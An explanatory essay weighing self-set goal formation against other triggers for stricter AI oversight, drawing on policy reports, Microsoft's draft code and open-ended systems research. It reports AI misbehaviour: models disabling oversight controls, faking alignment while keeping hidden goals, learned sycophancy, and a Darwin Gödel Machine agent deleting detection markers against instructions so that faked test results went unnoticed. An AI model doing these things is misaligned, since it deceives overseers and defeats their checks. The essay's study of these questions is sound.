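# Is self-generated goal formation the right trigger for heightened AI oversight?

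## What counts as a system's own goal, and what an oversight trigger does

Governments and AI companies put some AI systems under stricter rules than others, so they need a way to decide which systems those are. Some researchers and executives would apply the stricter rules once a system begins to set its own objectives. Others reply that systems pursuing the goals people gave them already do serious harm, so the rules should depend on what a system is free to do and how much damage it could cause.

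A program that trades shares can lose its owner a fortune while following its instructions exactly. It is a narrow system, built for one kind of task, and its only objective is the one its programmers wrote. A research agent, by contrast, might choose its own projects. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines over many steps, rather than only answering questions.) A rule based on self-generated goals would apply to the research agent but not to the trading program. If the rule were based on possible losses instead, it would cover the trading program, but may well not cover a research agent that can only write reports into a folder. Choosing between such rules requires some clarity about what makes a goal the system's own, and about what an oversight trigger can and can't do.

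### Four origins of a goal

A goal here is an outcome that a system steers its actions towards. Using the term does not imply that the system is conscious. A system can acquire goals in four ways, and a single agent can have goals from all four.

Suppose a shopkeeper gives an AI agent access to her website, advertising account and email, and tells it to raise sales. Raising sales is an assigned goal, because a person gave it to the system. Programmers can also assign a goal by writing it into code or building it into a reward, the score that training pushes a system to increase.

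After a week the agent works out that it can't raise sales much on the present advertising budget, and it asks for a larger one. Nobody told it to seek money, but it wants the money only as a step towards sales, which makes getting it a derived subgoal. A rough test is whether the agent would stop seeking a larger budget if it no longer had the sales goal. If it kept accumulating money after the shopkeeper had called off the sales drive, money would have become a final goal, something the agent pursues for its own sake.

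The agent also flatters. Its weekly reports dwell on what went well, and it praises the shopkeeper's ideas for the window display whatever their merits. This habit comes from training, in which people rated the underlying model's answers and whatever earned high marks was strengthened. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) lists such sycophancy among the problems that training on human ratings produces. Flattery is a learned goal, meaning that training instilled it without the developer, the shopkeeper or anyone else choosing it.

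Then one night the agent starts compiling a history of shop signs in the region. It fetches old photographs through the shop's account and files them in a directory that no one reads. No instruction covers the project, and it doesn't help the shop sell anything. It is a self-set goal, meaning one that no person assigned and that serves no assigned goal.

Sorting goals into derived and self-set is harder than the story suggests, because the answer depends largely on how broad the instruction was. An agent with a broad enough instruction could choose all its own projects without setting any goal of its own. If the shopkeeper had told the agent to spend its idle hours on whatever seemed worthwhile, the history of shop signs would serve that assigned goal and count as derived. Likewise, if a laboratory told the research agent to find something worth studying, every project it picked would be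 a step towards that assignment, even if the choice surprised the laboratory.

The line between learned and self-set goals is even less clear. Whatever led the agent to shop signs presumably came from its training too, perhaps as a general tendency to collect things. In practice, the two kinds of goal can be distinguished by timing, since the agent learned to flatter in training, before it saw the shop, but arrived at the shop-sign project during its work. Some cases will be borderline, and anyone writing a rule based on self-set goals would have to decide how to treat them.

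### Zeigler's three levels

Engineers were ranking machines by their independence long before present-day AI. For them autonomy was something to aim at: Zeigler (1990), in *High autonomy systems*, presented it as a design goal that calls for both control theory and artificial intelligence. Adewumi and colleagues take from Zeigler's work of that year a scale with three levels:

1. The system achieves objectives that someone has set.
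2. The system adapts to changes in its environment.
3. The system develops its own objectives.

A factory robot that repeats one weld on identical car bodies fits level 1. A self-driving car that reroutes around an unexpected road closure fits level 2, since its destination still comes from the passenger. Level 3 is what matters for this dispute, and its wording leaves open whether derived subgoals count. If they do, the shop agent reached level 3, the top of the scale, when it asked for a larger budget, and almost any agent that makes a plan reaches it too. If only self-set goals count, the budget request leaves the shop agent at level 2, and the history of shop signs moves it up to level 3. Learned goals have no obvious place on the scale, and a system that has learned to flatter its users could be at level 1.

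### Unsupervised is a different property from self-directed

In ordinary technical use, calling a system "autonomous" reveals little about its goals. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objects in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that AI and robotics use the word for a capacity to operate without human guidance and assume that the machine's goal is fixed. Philosophers generally use it for the capacity to decide one's own goal, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig's example is an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge or justice. A self-driving car does not choose its goal in this way, even with little human supervision.

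Official definitions divide in the same way. ISO/IEC (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention". It calls a system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions "automated". In its glossary, the German research institute bidt finds that this definition of autonomy contradicts others. bidt's *Autonomous systems* reports that the engineering academy acatech reserves the word for systems that can reach a *predetermined* goal without human control, and that a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". A draft aviation vocabulary from the British Standards Institution, BSI (2024), leaves out goals and treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control.

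The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, also uses the weaker sense of autonomy. In its *Recital 12*, autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The recital also allows a system's objectives to be explicit or implicit and to differ from its intended purpose. This leaves room for learned goals but does not make them part of what autonomy means.

Whether a system is supervised is separate from whether it chooses its own goals. The trading program runs unsupervised but chooses none of its goals. A research agent might choose all of its projects and still need a person's approval for every command it runs. Some definitions combine the two properties. Adewumi and colleagues call a system "fully autonomous" only if it is both at level 3 and without responsible human oversight, so assigning it a competent supervisor ends its full autonomy even if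 its goals stay the same. They also consider unsupervised weapons at level 2 enough of a threat to human survival, and in that case the threat comes from the lack of supervision. A law against "fully autonomous AI" could therefore cover different systems depending on how it defines the term.

### Triggers and their two errors

A trigger is a condition that puts a system under stricter oversight when it is met. Many triggers are numerical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value on some measure. Under US banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and faces closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

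Bank supervisors use a bank's assets as a proxy for the damage its collapse would do, because they can't measure that damage directly. AI regulators can't directly measure the harm a system might do either, so they look for something observable that tends to accompany it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives three practical considerations for choosing a proxy. The first is how early it can be known, since a developer that learns only after release that a rule applies can hardly change how it handles training data. The second is whether people agree on how to measure it. The third is whether outsiders can check it, and the report cites an AI rule in New York as a warning of what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them.

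Computing power does well on all three counts, which explains much of its popularity. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, and that the firms supplying the computers can confirm it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week, so reaching the EU threshold in that time would take about 53,000 chips. The threshold is precise but only distantly related to the risks that concern people. A model's capabilities are already an imperfect guide to risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) places training compute a step further away.

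Stand-ins also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of early rules that relied on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model and long the dominant one. Developers have since gotten a growing share of a model's ability from later training and from extra computation while the model runs.

Because the stand-in doesn't always match the danger, a trigger can miss a dangerous system or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Moving the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. If the quantity being measured is badly chosen, both errors occur wherever the threshold is set. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute thresholds have this problem in the control of AI weapons, where harmful systems can fall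 below the threshold while large models with no path to weapons use sit above it.

When few systems are dangerous, even an accurate trigger can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a trigger flags nine of those ten and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 systems, about 50 of them harmless. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged systems.

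### From logging to prohibition

Heightened oversight means any duties beyond the ordinary ones. Some are light, such as an operator keeping logs of what the system did or a developer registering it with a government office. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties like registration because a false alarm means some unnecessary paperwork for a company. The paper calls this harm practically negligible beside the risks at stake, but it asks for careful cost-benefit analysis before a threshold restricts how companies may deploy a model.

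Reporting duties are somewhat more demanding. A developer may have to publish its safety tests or tell a regulator about serious incidents. Live monitoring goes further by tracking the system while it runs. Brundage and colleues want automated monitoring to supplement periodic inspections, because an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They also propose outside audits, in which independent experts check a company's safety claims against confidential material. They define four levels of assurance for these audits and judge the top two not yet feasible.

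Requiring human approval restricts the system's actions directly. The shop agent could draft an advertising campaign, but it couldn't spend any money until the shopkeeper agreed. This can stop a harmful act before it happens, but it also removes much of the speed that made the agent worth having.

Short of a ban, the heaviest duties are those that apply before a system can be sold. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how the EU AI Act sorts systems into four tiers, from minimal risk to prohibited practices. High-risk systems, in fields such as employment and law enforcement, must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) before sale. They must also have human oversight and extensive documentation. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes other precautionary tools, including licensing and regulatory sandboxes, in which new technology is tried under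 a regulator's supervision.

So it may be sensible to require logs on the basis of a trigger that would be reckless to use for a ban. Regulators can also work in stages. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then use closer evaluation to decide which protective measures a model needs. Brundage and colleagues raise the option of letting expert regulators quickly exempt systems that a threshold wrongly covers.

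### The candidate triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds for AI models into four families, according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of development, the model itself or its effects on the world. None of its examples looks at where a system's goals come from. With that candidate added, along with others from outside the report, the main proposals are these:

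- Under a goal-formation trigger, stricter oversight begins when a system adopts objectives that no person assigned.
- An open-endedness trigger applies to systems that keep producing things that are new to an observer and from which the observer can learn.
- An action-scope trigger follows the set of actions a system can take, given its tools, permissions and access.
- An impact trigger follows how much a system's actions could change the world, including how hard the change would be to reverse.
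- A capability trigger relies on tests of what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit.
- A compute trigger counts the operations that went into training.
- A domain trigger depends on where people use the system, for instance in hiring or in the courts.
- A size trigger looks at the developer's revenue or headcount, or at the number of people who use its product.

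## The view that danger begins when a system sets its own goals

The case for a goal-formation trigger begins with responsibility. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. An assigned goal ties a system to a person who can explain the goal, withdraw it and answer for the results.
2. A self-set goal has no such tie.
3. When a capable system pursues a goal without that tie, nobody can correct the system by correcting its instructions, because the goal never came from them.
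4. A sufficiently capable system might also get around other kinds of correction, such as retraining or a shutdown.
5. Oversight must therefore tighten before systems start to set their own goals, while correction still works.

The shopkeeper's agent illustrates premise 3. If it spends too much on advertising, she can call off the sales drive, and the agent no longer has a reason to spend. She never asked for the history of shop signs, so she has no instruction to withdraw. She can forbid the project, but this works only if the agent gives her instructions more weight than its project. That condition hardly matters for a shop agent, since she can change the password. Premise 4 concerns systems for which that fallback might fail.

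Premise 2 is open to a legal objection. A farmer may have to pay for sheep his dog killed even if he never told it to chase them, and a legislature could likewise make the shopkeeper or the developer liable for what an agent does in pursuit of goals it set itself. That would restore accountability, but it wouldn't give anyone control of the agent.

Learned goals are a bigger problem. Nobody chose the agent's habit of flattery, and telling the agent to stop may not work, because the habit came from training. Premises 2 and 3 therefore apply to flattery about as well as they apply to the shop signs, but a trigger that counts only self-set goals would miss it. Supporters could widen the trigger to every goal that no person assigned, but it would then catch nearly all models, because training leaves most of them with some tendencies that nobody chose.

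### What supporters of the view have said

The fullest statement of this view comes from Adewumi and colleagues, machine-learning researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. They argue that human survival would be at stake if an AI system replaced its human-assigned goal with one detrimental to humanity. They also say their position has no time limit, because some of their arguments would hold however good the technology became.

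Some supporters of this view consider the objection that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, since for Kant acting autonomously means acting on universal moral principles. They reply that people have autonomy too, yet every generation has had wars and discrimination. That reply is enough, because they only have to show that nobody can count on self-set goals being good, not that the goals will be bad.

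But only a few of the paper's 12 arguments depend on self-set goals. Biased decisions, job losses, security flaws and users' blind trust would be just as troubling in systems that pursue assigned goals. The security argument even counts against the paper's view, because attackers can plant hidden behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data, and Adewumi and colleagues remark that a model under such outside influence arguably isn't autonomous. The paper is also vague about what should happen once a system reaches level 3. It calls for "responsible human oversight" and leaves developers and other stakeholders to decide what that means in each use case.

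In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio counts far more goals as a system's own. He defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and pursues its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". The shop agent met that definition when it asked for a larger advertising budget. Bengio reasons that a system has to work out how to achieve what people ask of it, which amounts to forming subgoals. He reserves "fully autonomous" for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, which he considers the most dangerous case.

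But Bengio judges danger by what a system's goals are, wherever they came from. He calls a superintelligent autonomous system potentially rogue unless its goals firmly protect both people and the natural world. In his simplest scenario, a person who wants to destroy humanity gives a system that goal. In another, people ask an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population. A trigger based on self-set goals would miss both systems, because an investigator could trace their goals to human instructions. Bengio would prefer to limit agency itself, and the safest AI he can imagine has none.

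Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, quotes Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, from a television interview: "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." A system could improve itself without setting its own goals, for example by rewriting its code to get better at a task a person gave it. Confino also summarizes Schmidt as expecting systems that make decisions on their own and wanting people to step in at that stage, which is closer to the goal-formation view.

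Schmidt's example, however, starts with a person telling the computer to "learn everything and do everything". That is an assigned goal, though an absurdly broad one, and nearly anything the machine did next would count as a subgoal derived from it. He also wants someone ready to unplug the system and some assurance that the AI can't counteract a shutdown. Both demands make sense for any powerful system, wherever its goals come from.

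### What Suleyman's "and" changes

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, treats goal-setting as one condition among four. In Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief warns future systems may need “military-grade intervention”*, he describes a system that can improve itself by modifying its own code, "combined with the ability to set its own goals", act autonomously and accrue its own resources. He says that in five to ten years, stopping such a system would require "military-grade intervention". The list he gave on BBC radio left out resources. Shehadi's *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* reports that he worried about systems that improve themselves, set their own goals and operate with complete autonomy.

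Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations. A trigger based on goal-setting alone would cover eight of them. Suleyman's longer list covers one and his shorter list two, whereas joining the four conditions with "or" would cover 15. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so these counts don't give the number of systems that each rule would catch. Some examples make the difference clearer:

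| System | Improves itself | Sets its own goals | Acts autonomously | Gains resources | Goal-setting alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program that reinvests its profits | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not caught | Not caught |
| Research agent that picks its own projects and writes reports into a folder | No | Yes | Yes | No | Caught | Not caught |
| Agent told to make money, which rewrites its own code and rents servers with the proceeds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not caught | Not caught |
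| The same agent after it abandons money-making for a project of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caught | Caught |

If heightened oversight required all four conditions, it wouldn't apply to the research agent, which is probably harmless. But it also wouldn't apply to the money-making agent as long as that agent does what its owner asked, even though it is growing more capable and richer without anyone's approval. Using goal-setting as the only trigger would miss that agent too.

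Suleyman was describing a system that only an army could stop, and by that stage ordinary oversight would already have failed. A rule to prevent this would have to apply earlier, perhaps when a system met at least two of the conditions. That would cover 11 of the 16 combinations, including the trading program and the research agent, so the rule could sensibly impose only light duties.

If the danger requires all four conditions, removing any one of them would prevent it. Goal-setting is probably the hardest to remove, because an operator can change a system's permissions to cap its spending or require approval for its actions, but has no comparable setting to stop it from forming a goal. Taken literally, Suleyman's list is a reason to control autonomy and resources first, which weakens the case for using goal formation as the trigger.

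### Full autonomy as control that people give up

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also oppose "fully autonomous" AI, but they mean something else by the phrase. Their scale measures how much control over a program passes from people to the model. At the lowest level, the model processes text and has no influence on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, it chooses between paths that a programmer laid out, decides which tools to use, and decides whether to carry on with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

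A system's level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale does not depend on where its objective came from. Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a fault in its website, and the agent writes and runs the code to do it. Mitchell and colleagues would put that agent at their highest level, but it is at level 1 or 2 on Zeigler's scale because the company set the objective. A model that proposes research questions nobody asked for, in text that a person reads before anything else happens, would be near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but could be at level 3 on Zeigler's.

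Adewumi and colleagues cite this paper in support because it finds that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. The finding concerns control that people have ceded, so it doesn't show that risk jumps when a system starts to set objectives. It would instead support a trigger based on control, but that trigger would also raise false alarms. Coding agents that write and run programs are now ordinary commercial products, and a ban at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale would cover many of them.

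### Microsoft's policy

Suleyman has gone further than the others in turning his warning into company policy. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) commits Microsoft AI to systems that far exceed human ability but remain within limits. He wants them to work on particular problems, mostly in particular domains, with restricted autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while human doctors solve about 20% at most.

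The essay never mentions systems setting their own goals. Suleyman is worried about containment, meaning the ability to secure and control a system, and he argues that a system that keeps improving itself would need to be contained and aligned forever. He proposes building narrow systems to make this easier. A diagnostic system has little occasion to choose an objective, because its designers have already chosen one. In effect, Microsoft would act on the argument's conclusion by not building the systems the trigger is meant to catch. But this approach doesn't deal with narrow systems that are dangerous in themselves. A criminal could do enormous damage with a superhuman system for finding software flaws, even if the system stayed within its domain.

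Rules for the company's models followed on 14 September 2026, with the draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require the models:

- never to resist correction or shutdown;
- to communicate in ways that people can understand;
- to treat any violation of the code as a failure.

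Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that the models may not hide their reasoning. The rules also ban weapons, judging by the headline of KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026). Microsoft allowed six weeks for public comment on the 37-page draft, and Suleyman said the company would then use the code to train its models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

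Parts of the draft fit the argument from responsibility closely. The duty to accept correction is meant to keep premise 3 from ever coming true. The draft also asserts that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood for it. This would leave people and companies responsible for what the models do, as premise 1 requires.

But these duties apply whether or not a system forms its own goals. A model that resisted shutdown to finish a spreadsheet for its user would break the code as much as one that resisted to pursue its own project. The code's treatment of every violation as a failure is aimed at assigned goals. BNN Bloomberg explains it as a response to the worry that AI may go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task. The code doesn't depend on goal formation as a trigger and would apply to every model trained on it, all the time.

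Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) singles out the most advanced models for closer attention and assesses them for dangerous abilities. It defines "advanced autonomy" as the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research, and "loss of control" as the ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Neither definition mentions where a model's goals come from.

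The code also depends on the process that produces learned goals. Microsoft can train a model to accept shutdown, but other developers have trained models to be honest and got some flattery as well, so the company would have to test whether its training had worked.

### Weapons that set no objectives

The strongest evidence against a goal-formation trigger comes from its supporters. Adewumi and colleagues accept that unsupervised weapons at level 2, which set no objectives, could threaten human survival. For example, an officer might send out a swarm of drones with orders to destroy enemy vehicles, leaving each drone to find its own route and pick its own targets. The officer gave the order and can answer for it, so the tie in premise 1 is intact. But that tie doesn't protect anyone if the swarm attacks the wrong people before the officer can call it back.

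The concession is consistent with all the premises, which are meant to show that self-set goals are dangerous. The premises could all be true even if assigned goals were dangerous too. It therefore doesn't follow from "self-set goals are dangerous" that "danger begins with self-set goals", and the case for starting strict oversight at level 3 and no earlier depends on that inference.

Adewumi and colleagues point to "meaningful human control" over weapons, a remedy that doesn't depend on goals and includes the power to suspend an attack. They cite an open letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond such control, signed by more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers, and a proposal to make meaningful human control a guiding principle for AI in general. A supporter of the goal-formation trigger could coherently make an exception for weapons, but a system that runs a power grid or trades shares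 can also do great damage while pursuing an assigned goal, and each would need its own exception.

### The fifteen pieces of evidence

In an appendix, Adewumi and colleagues list 15 pieces of recent evidence of misaligned values and other risks. Each is a short description with a link. Sorted by what happened, they look like this:

| What happened | Entries | Number | Self-set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
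| An AI model gave false or deceptive answers | A fake podcast transcript; invented cases in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca; empty promises about fluid-dynamics simulations; deceptive responses from the model Llama-3.3-70B | 4 | 0 |
| A chatbot produced offensive or harmful conversation | Microsoft's Tay; Grok's praise of Hitler; a Swedish party's greetings to Hitler and others; Bland AI's request for nude photos from a hypothetical teenager; a man's "awakening" and a teenager's suicide | 5 | 0 |
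| A machine malfunctioned or crashed | A fatal crash involving Tesla's self-driving software; a Unitree humanoid robot that went "berserk" | 2 | 0 |
| People tested or hacked a robot | The robot Erbai, which lured other robots away in a controlled test; a hacked Ecovacs vacuum cleaner | 2 | 0 |
| No AI system misbehaved | A hackathon on detecting deception; job cuts at Microsoft and other firms | 2 | 0 |

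As described, none of the 15 cases involves a system that set its own objective. Erbai comes closest, because a robot that leads others astray sounds as if it has plans, but according to its entry, this happened in a controlled test. The word "berserk" also suggests that the robot had a will of its own, but faulty control software is a far more likely explanation for its violent thrashing. Learned goals may have contributed to several of the chatbot cases. For example, a chatbot that has learned to please its users has some reason to promise a simulation it can't deliver.

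The body of the paper has stronger material. Adewumi and colleagues say that Meinke and colleagues (2024) observed leading models modifying their goals. But they also say that those models tried to disable oversight controls "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal", which makes the evasion look like a derived subgoal. They also cite experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in which models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing different goals. These experiments are better evidence for premise 3, because the models kept a goal that wasn't in their current instructions. But the models had learned that goal in earlier training rather than setting it themselves.

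Supporters can answer that systems able to set their own goals hardly exist yet, and that the purpose of acting early is to prevent disasters before there are any to cite. That is a fair reason to prepare, but it means the case for the trigger rests on its premises, with little support so far from recorded harm. If a goal-formation trigger had been in force since 2016, when Tay began posting offensive tweets, it would have flagged none of the systems in the appendix.

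## The view that open-ended systems need rules of their own

Some AI systems keep inventing tasks for themselves for as long as they run. They are open-ended if their output also stays new and instructive to an observer. An open-endedness trigger would put such systems under stricter oversight, regardless of where their goals came from. The argument for this is that a safety check assesses a system only as it is at the time of the check, and an open-ended system may soon behave quite differently.

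### How a system sets its own tasks

Open-ended systems generally work in a loop. The system proposes a task, attempts it, evaluates whether the result is new or useful, stores the result, and uses what it has stored to propose the next task.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, described in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is a fairly simple example. It is a language model trained on programming puzzles that it wrote itself. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. For one kind of puzzle, the model writes a program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to find the output, discarding any program that crashes. The same model then has to predict the output. In the other two kinds, it has to work out a missing input or a missing program. Valid puzzles are stored, and the prompt for the next batch includes a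 few of them with an instruction to write something different.

Training rewards the model for solving puzzles and also for proposing good ones. To score a proposal, the model attempts the puzzle several times, and the software records *s*, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward for proposing the puzzle is then:

- 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1;
- 1 − *s* otherwise.

A puzzle earns 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, 0.125 if it solves it in seven, and nothing if it always or never solves it. The formula pushes the model towards puzzles that it can only just solve. Without any human-written puzzles, this training raised the average mathematics scores of two versions of the model by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

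The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to its own program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent, which uses a language model to edit software. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature that might help.
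3. It writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
5. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and later rounds can pick it as a parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a standard programming test, up from 20.0%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system proposed new features without being told to, including a tool for replacing one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and a way to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The archive matters because a poor version can have good descendants. Performance dipped twice along the best agent's line of descent, and gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive.

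In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for proposing improvements never changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too, so the system can improve the way it improves itself. Its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 on a test of designing rewards for a simulated robot, and from zero to 0.710 on predicting which papers a conference would accept, though part of the second gain came from learning to give answers in the required format.

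These systems choose a good deal for themselves, but their builders still fix the standard of success:

| System | What the system chooses | What its builders fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | The individual puzzles | The three kinds of puzzle, the reward formulas and the software that checks answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Which features to add to its code, and how | The tests, the underlying language model, and the rules for keeping agents and picking parents |
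| *Hyperagents* system | The same, and also how it looks for improvements | The tests and scoring, the underlying language model and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents |

Every feature the Darwin Gödel Machine proposes is meant to raise its score on a test that people chose. Its proposals are therefore derived subgoals, and a trigger based only on self-set goals would miss all three systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future version in which the tasks evolve along with the agent, which they say would be closer to a truly open-ended process.

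A system can still meet a fixed standard of success in the wrong way. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the machine to fix a fault in its underlying language model, which sometimes made up test results instead of running the tests. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring software treated markers in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One agent earned a perfect score by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The faking continued, but the scoring software could no longer detect it. Agents cheated like this more often when they could read the scoring software's code.

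### The formal definition

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system's outputs. After studying the first *t* outputs, the observer tries to predict a later one, number *T*. The size of the error is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E denotes the average over any randomness in the outputs. An open-ended system must meet two conditions.

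The first is novelty:

∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T*′ > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

If the observer stops learning at any point, every later output will eventually be followed by one that the observer would predict less well.

The second is learnability:

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *t*′ < *T*: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

That is, an observer who has studied a longer history always predicts a given output better. Some invented numbers show the two conditions together:

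| What the observer has studied | Error on output 30 | Error on output 40 | Error on output 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Outputs 1 to 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Both conditions are necessary. Random static on a television is unpredictable in a sense, but it fails the novelty condition because once an observer has learned that all the dots are equally likely, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If someone keeps switching the television to new and unrelated kinds of noise, the observer may be surprised each time, but the sequence fails the learnability condition because studying the old channels doesn't help predict the next one.

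Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as open-ended. During training it kept finding ways to play that were new to experts, who improved by studying them. They also count AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, but only for about a month of training, because it produced little that was new after that. The language models of 2024 did not meet their definition because they had learned from a fixed set of data, which an observer could in principle learn too.

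The paper claims more broadly that any AI able to outperform people across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. If so, a trigger based on open-endedness would eventually cover the most capable systems, but it would also cover a harmless program that plays Go.

### Whose surprise counts

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it, so a regulator using open-endedness as a trigger would first have to choose the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an oracle that already knows the perfect strategy for Go. A Go program wouldn't be open-ended to the oracle, because nothing the program did would be new. For an average player, the program would stop being open-ended once its play became too strange to learn from. Only observers somewhere in between, such as professional players, would find it open-ended throughout.

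If a legal rule used this definition, people could disagree about whether a system met it. A developer could say that its own engineers find nothing surprising in what the system does, and a critic could reply that everyone else does. Hughes and colleagues answer that the definition becomes objective once somebody specifies the observer. A regulator could then measure open-endedness by having a panel of people or a language model predict the system's outputs, but it would still have to defend its choice of observer.

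A harder problem is that the stricter rules could stop applying to a system just when experts no longer understand it. Suppose a regulator appoints a panel of chemists, and a system's discoveries become so complicated that studying the earlier ones no longer helps the chemists predict the next. The system would no longer be learnable, so it would no longer meet the definition of open-ended. Hughes and colleagues recognize that such a system would not count as open-ended for people and might be unsafe. A law could avoid this problem by continuing to cover any system that had once met the definition. It could also drop the learnability condition, but then it would cover systems that produce only noise.

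The definition also covers every future output, but an inspector has only a finite record. AdA would have looked open-ended for its first few weeks. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by describing open-endedness over a stated period, so a practical rule would have to specify that period.

### Why one safety check isn't enough

The argument for separate rules comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper for ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and add a measure of harm. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that an output *A* would do, and let *M<sub>t</sub>* stand for what an evaluator knows at time *t*. The estimated risk is the harm the evaluator expects:

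*R<sub>t</sub>*(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M<sub>t</sub>*]

An output is acceptable if its estimated risk is no higher than some limit ε. Certification fails if an earlier output, at time *t*′, is within the limit and a later one, at time *t*\*, is above it:

*R<sub>t</sub>*(*A<sub>t′</sub>*) ≤ ε and *R<sub>t</sub>*(*A<sub>t\*</sub>*) > ε, where *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*

Suppose a company runs an open-ended system that designs industrial chemicals, and the regulator sets the risk limit at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In January an evaluator rates the risk of a new glue at 0.02 and certifies the system. In June the system designs a solvent that gives off a poisonous gas, with a risk of 0.20, four times the limit. The certification has failed, even though the evaluator may have rated the glue correctly, because the glue was wrongly treated as a fair sample of the system's later designs.

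However, the condition is much too easy to meet to distinguish open-ended systems from others. An ordinary chatbot also meets it if it gives someone a soup recipe one day and advice on burglary the next. The formula also doesn't mention novelty, and novelty alone does no harm, as a surprising move in Go shows. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a parallel condition, for alignment with human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

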